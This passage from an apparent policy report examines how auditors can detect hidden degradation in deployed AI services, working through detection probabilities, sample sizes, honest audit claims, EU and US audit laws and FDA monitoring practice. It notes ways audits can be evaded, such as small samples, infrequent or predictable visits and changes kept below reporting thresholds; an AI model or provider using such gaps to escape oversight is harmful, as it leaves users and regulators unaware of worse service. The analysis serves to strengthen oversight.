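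The chance of detecting the fault by the end of March depends on when it begins. It is 91 percent if 48 deployments are already faulty at the first visit, 79 percent if they become faulty between the first and second visits, and 55 percent if they become faulty between the second and third. The auditor would have to test about 36 deployments every month to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the fault at the first visit after it begins.

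A single confirmed faulty deployment would rule out a clean result but give little indication of how far the fault had spread. Detecting one in a sample of 36 is compatible with a defect share anywhere from 0.1 to 23 percent. The auditor would have to draw a larger sample to narrow that range.

### What the auditor may sign

If all three visits find nothing, the auditor may sign this sentence:

> We would have had about a 90 percent chance of finding excessive dose recommendations by the end of March if at least 48 of the 475 deployments we could reach had been making them in 2 percent or more of their answers to the kind of question we asked since our first visit in January. This assumes that those deployments behaved under test as they do in ordinary use. We have no evidence about the 25 we could not reach.

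The auditor can make only a weaker claim about all 500 deployments. If all 25 unreachable deployments were faulty, 73 deployments in total would have to be faulty for 48 of the reachable ones to be faulty. The audit therefore had a 90 percent chance of detecting a defect share of 14.6 percent across the whole population, rather than 10 percent.

A press office might prefer something shorter:

> There is a 90 percent chance that fewer than 10 percent of the provider's deployments are faulty.

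The data do not support this claim, because it covers deployments that nobody tested and is based on confusing the chance of finding a fault with the chance that there is none.

Another tempting sentence goes further still:

> The provider's service did not get worse between January and March.

The audit was designed to detect excessive dose recommendations occurring in 2 percent of answers. If the 48 deployments had made them in only 0.2 percent of answers, the audit would have had an 11 percent chance of detecting the fault. It did not measure general accuracy. Even if the auditor had graded the 1,800 answers for accuracy and compared them with 1,800 earlier answers to different questions, the auditor would have missed a fall from 80 to 77 percent in every deployment about four times in ten.

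### Who has to be audited, and how often

Several laws now call for monitoring or audits of AI systems. The EU has the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, and Illinois passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) in 2026. California followed in September 2026 with one law on auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) and another on verification bodies (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). None of these laws sets a minimum sample or requires secret inspection dates.

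| Rule | Who checks | How often | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | The provider itself | Throughout the system's life | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| EU Digital Services Act | An independent auditor | Every year | Yes, for very large platforms |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, from 2029 | Not set | Only if another law requires the audit |
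| California SB 813 | A body that the state has approved | Not set | No |

Article 72 comes closest to addressing hidden degradation because it concerns how a system performs after release, but it leaves the checking to the provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, complicates the article's start date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

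Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives an earlier date for some products. Its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in products, such as toys and medical devices, that already fall under certain EU safety laws, so makers of those products may not have until 2028. How they must monitor is also unsettled, because the European Commission still has to publish guidance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

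The Digital Services Act has required regular reports for longer, but frequent reporting has not made the figures reliable. Burnat and Davidson cite studies of the EU's database of moderation decisions that found inconsistencies persisting from one reporting cycle to the next. They also cite their own earlier work, which found that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta had restricted the automated access outsiders would need to verify such reports.

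### What the American laws let an auditor see

The Illinois law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require an independent audit. In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result.

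The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention access to running deployments. It also lets the developer choose and hire the auditor, so the developer will normally know when the audit takes place.

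The larger gap is that an auditor could probably complete the audit from documents and interviews, without asking the model any questions. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this duty and related ones, such as publishing a report on each new model, and assesses its internal controls. A developer whose chatbot had begun giving slightly worse medical answers would pass as long as it had followed its framework.

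A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is large enough to count. Switching to compressed weights or adding one line to a system prompt could easily fall below that threshold.

Yearly audits are too infrequent to catch many real faults while they last. Of Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in 2026, the lower effort setting lasted longest, at 34 days. A test on one random day of the year would have had a 9 percent chance of falling within that period. An auditor who asked for past settings and routing records could have found the change at any time, but the Illinois law does not specify how much operating history a developer must keep.

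California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not itself require anyone to be audited. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must be on a public register. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the same company within the past 12 months.

This law comes closest to requiring the claim described above. The audit report must state its scope, the basis of its results and its limitations, including any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". When registering, auditors must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of their methods. An auditor could meet these duties by reporting the 25 unreachable deployments and the 1,000 trial runs, but would not have to give a detection probability. Auditors must keep the supporting records for at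 least ten years, which would let someone regrade old answers. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting rules by following their profession's standards if the report covers the same subjects.

SB 813 may eventually lead auditors to report the missing numbers. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which will have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency could ask them for a detection probability and a measured sensitivity. But the law does not require developers to hire such an organization. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit took place counts as evidence but does not settle the case.

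At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that treats monitoring after deployment as essential, as Dolin and colleagues note. Such a framework can recommend that a company monitor its models without specifying how small a decline the company must be able to detect.

### What medicine has learned about monitoring

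Medical AI is a useful comparison because the FDA examines these tools before they go on sale and still has trouble tracking them afterwards. Dolin and colleagues report that the FDA's guidelines for medical software already call for statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. They cite a review in which 9 percent of registered tools had a plan for this monitoring. That review studied gaps in reporting, so some of the other 91 percent may have had unpublished plans.

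Without planned monitoring, regulators rely on reports of harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of such reports for AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often vague or misleading. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2 percent of devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of harm after sale and that 5.8 percent had been recalled, lower rates than for other devices. AI devices may be safer, or faults may go unreported because a doctor who sees a wrong diagnosis may not realize that the software has got worse. Nobody knows what share of faults these reports catch, whereas a clean sample comes with a detection probability.

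Dolin and colleagues consider monitoring statistically valid if it has explicit error rates, rests on assumptions stated in advance and can be reproduced. Besides testing for a drop larger than a set tolerance, they propose testing whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum. Because that minimum does not move, the second test can also catch small losses that add up over many updates.

Both tests start by assuming that the tool is still good enough, which favours a provider that collects little data. Suppose a diagnostic tool's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 80 percent and the tolerance is 5 points. With 100 cases before and 100 after, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the tolerance test has about a 26 percent chance of raising an alarm. With 1,000 cases in each period, it has a 94 percent chance. A rule that required only a valid test with a stated false-alarm rate would let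 the provider use only 100 cases before and 100 after.

A regulator can reverse the burden of proof by requiring the provider to show that the drop is smaller than the tolerance. A provider with too few cases will then fail, which gives it a reason to collect more. If the tool's accuracy is still 90 percent, the provider needs about 450 cases from each period for an 80 percent chance of passing.

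Those cases can be hard to collect because the true diagnosis may not be known until months after the prediction or may require an expensive test, so hospitals often use substitutes such as billing codes, which have their own errors. Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to tools that make predictions, such as risk scores. They exclude language models, whose answers vary from one run to the next and whose users keep changing what they ask.

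### Fixed minimums or discretion?

One reason to leave sample sizes to the auditor's judgement is that the right number varies widely. For the same fault and the same 90 percent chance of detection, an auditor may need to inspect 23 deployments or more than 1,000, depending on how many prompts each one receives. The right number also depends on the stakes. A tool that suggests drug doses needs a closer search than one that corrects spelling, so a single number for both would be too low for the first or wasteful for the second. Burnat and Davidson suggest that European law leaves methods open for a similar reason, to accommodate platforms of very different sizes.

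Letting auditors decide how much to inspect works badly when the audited company chooses the auditor. Under the Illinois law, the fee can't depend on the result, but a developer can still hire whoever offers the cheapest audit. In the example of 500 deployments, an auditor who made one visit instead of three would have only a 55 percent chance of finding the faults, and if it missed them it could truthfully report that it had found none. Developers can black out trade secrets in the published report, and a reader of the summary might not be able to tell the two audits apart. A fixed minimum would prevent the cheapest audits, and in the simulation of platform reports it was the only policy that caught a platform that used small samples to avoid detection.

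A better rule for most purposes would specify the claim an audit must support and let the auditor choose the sample, as the American stockpile rule does. A regulator could require a 90 percent chance of finding, within three months, a fault that affects a tenth of deployments, and set a stricter limit for more dangerous uses. The auditor would have to publish the sample size and the measured sensitivity so anyone could check the arithmetic.

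Such a rule would also suit small companies. A company with 20 deployments can't supply a sample of 36. If two of its deployments had the dosing fault, testing all 20 with 50 questions each would give an 86 percent chance of finding at least one. Asking 60 questions each would raise the chance to 90 percent and take 1,200 questions in total, fewer than the 1,800 in the larger audit.
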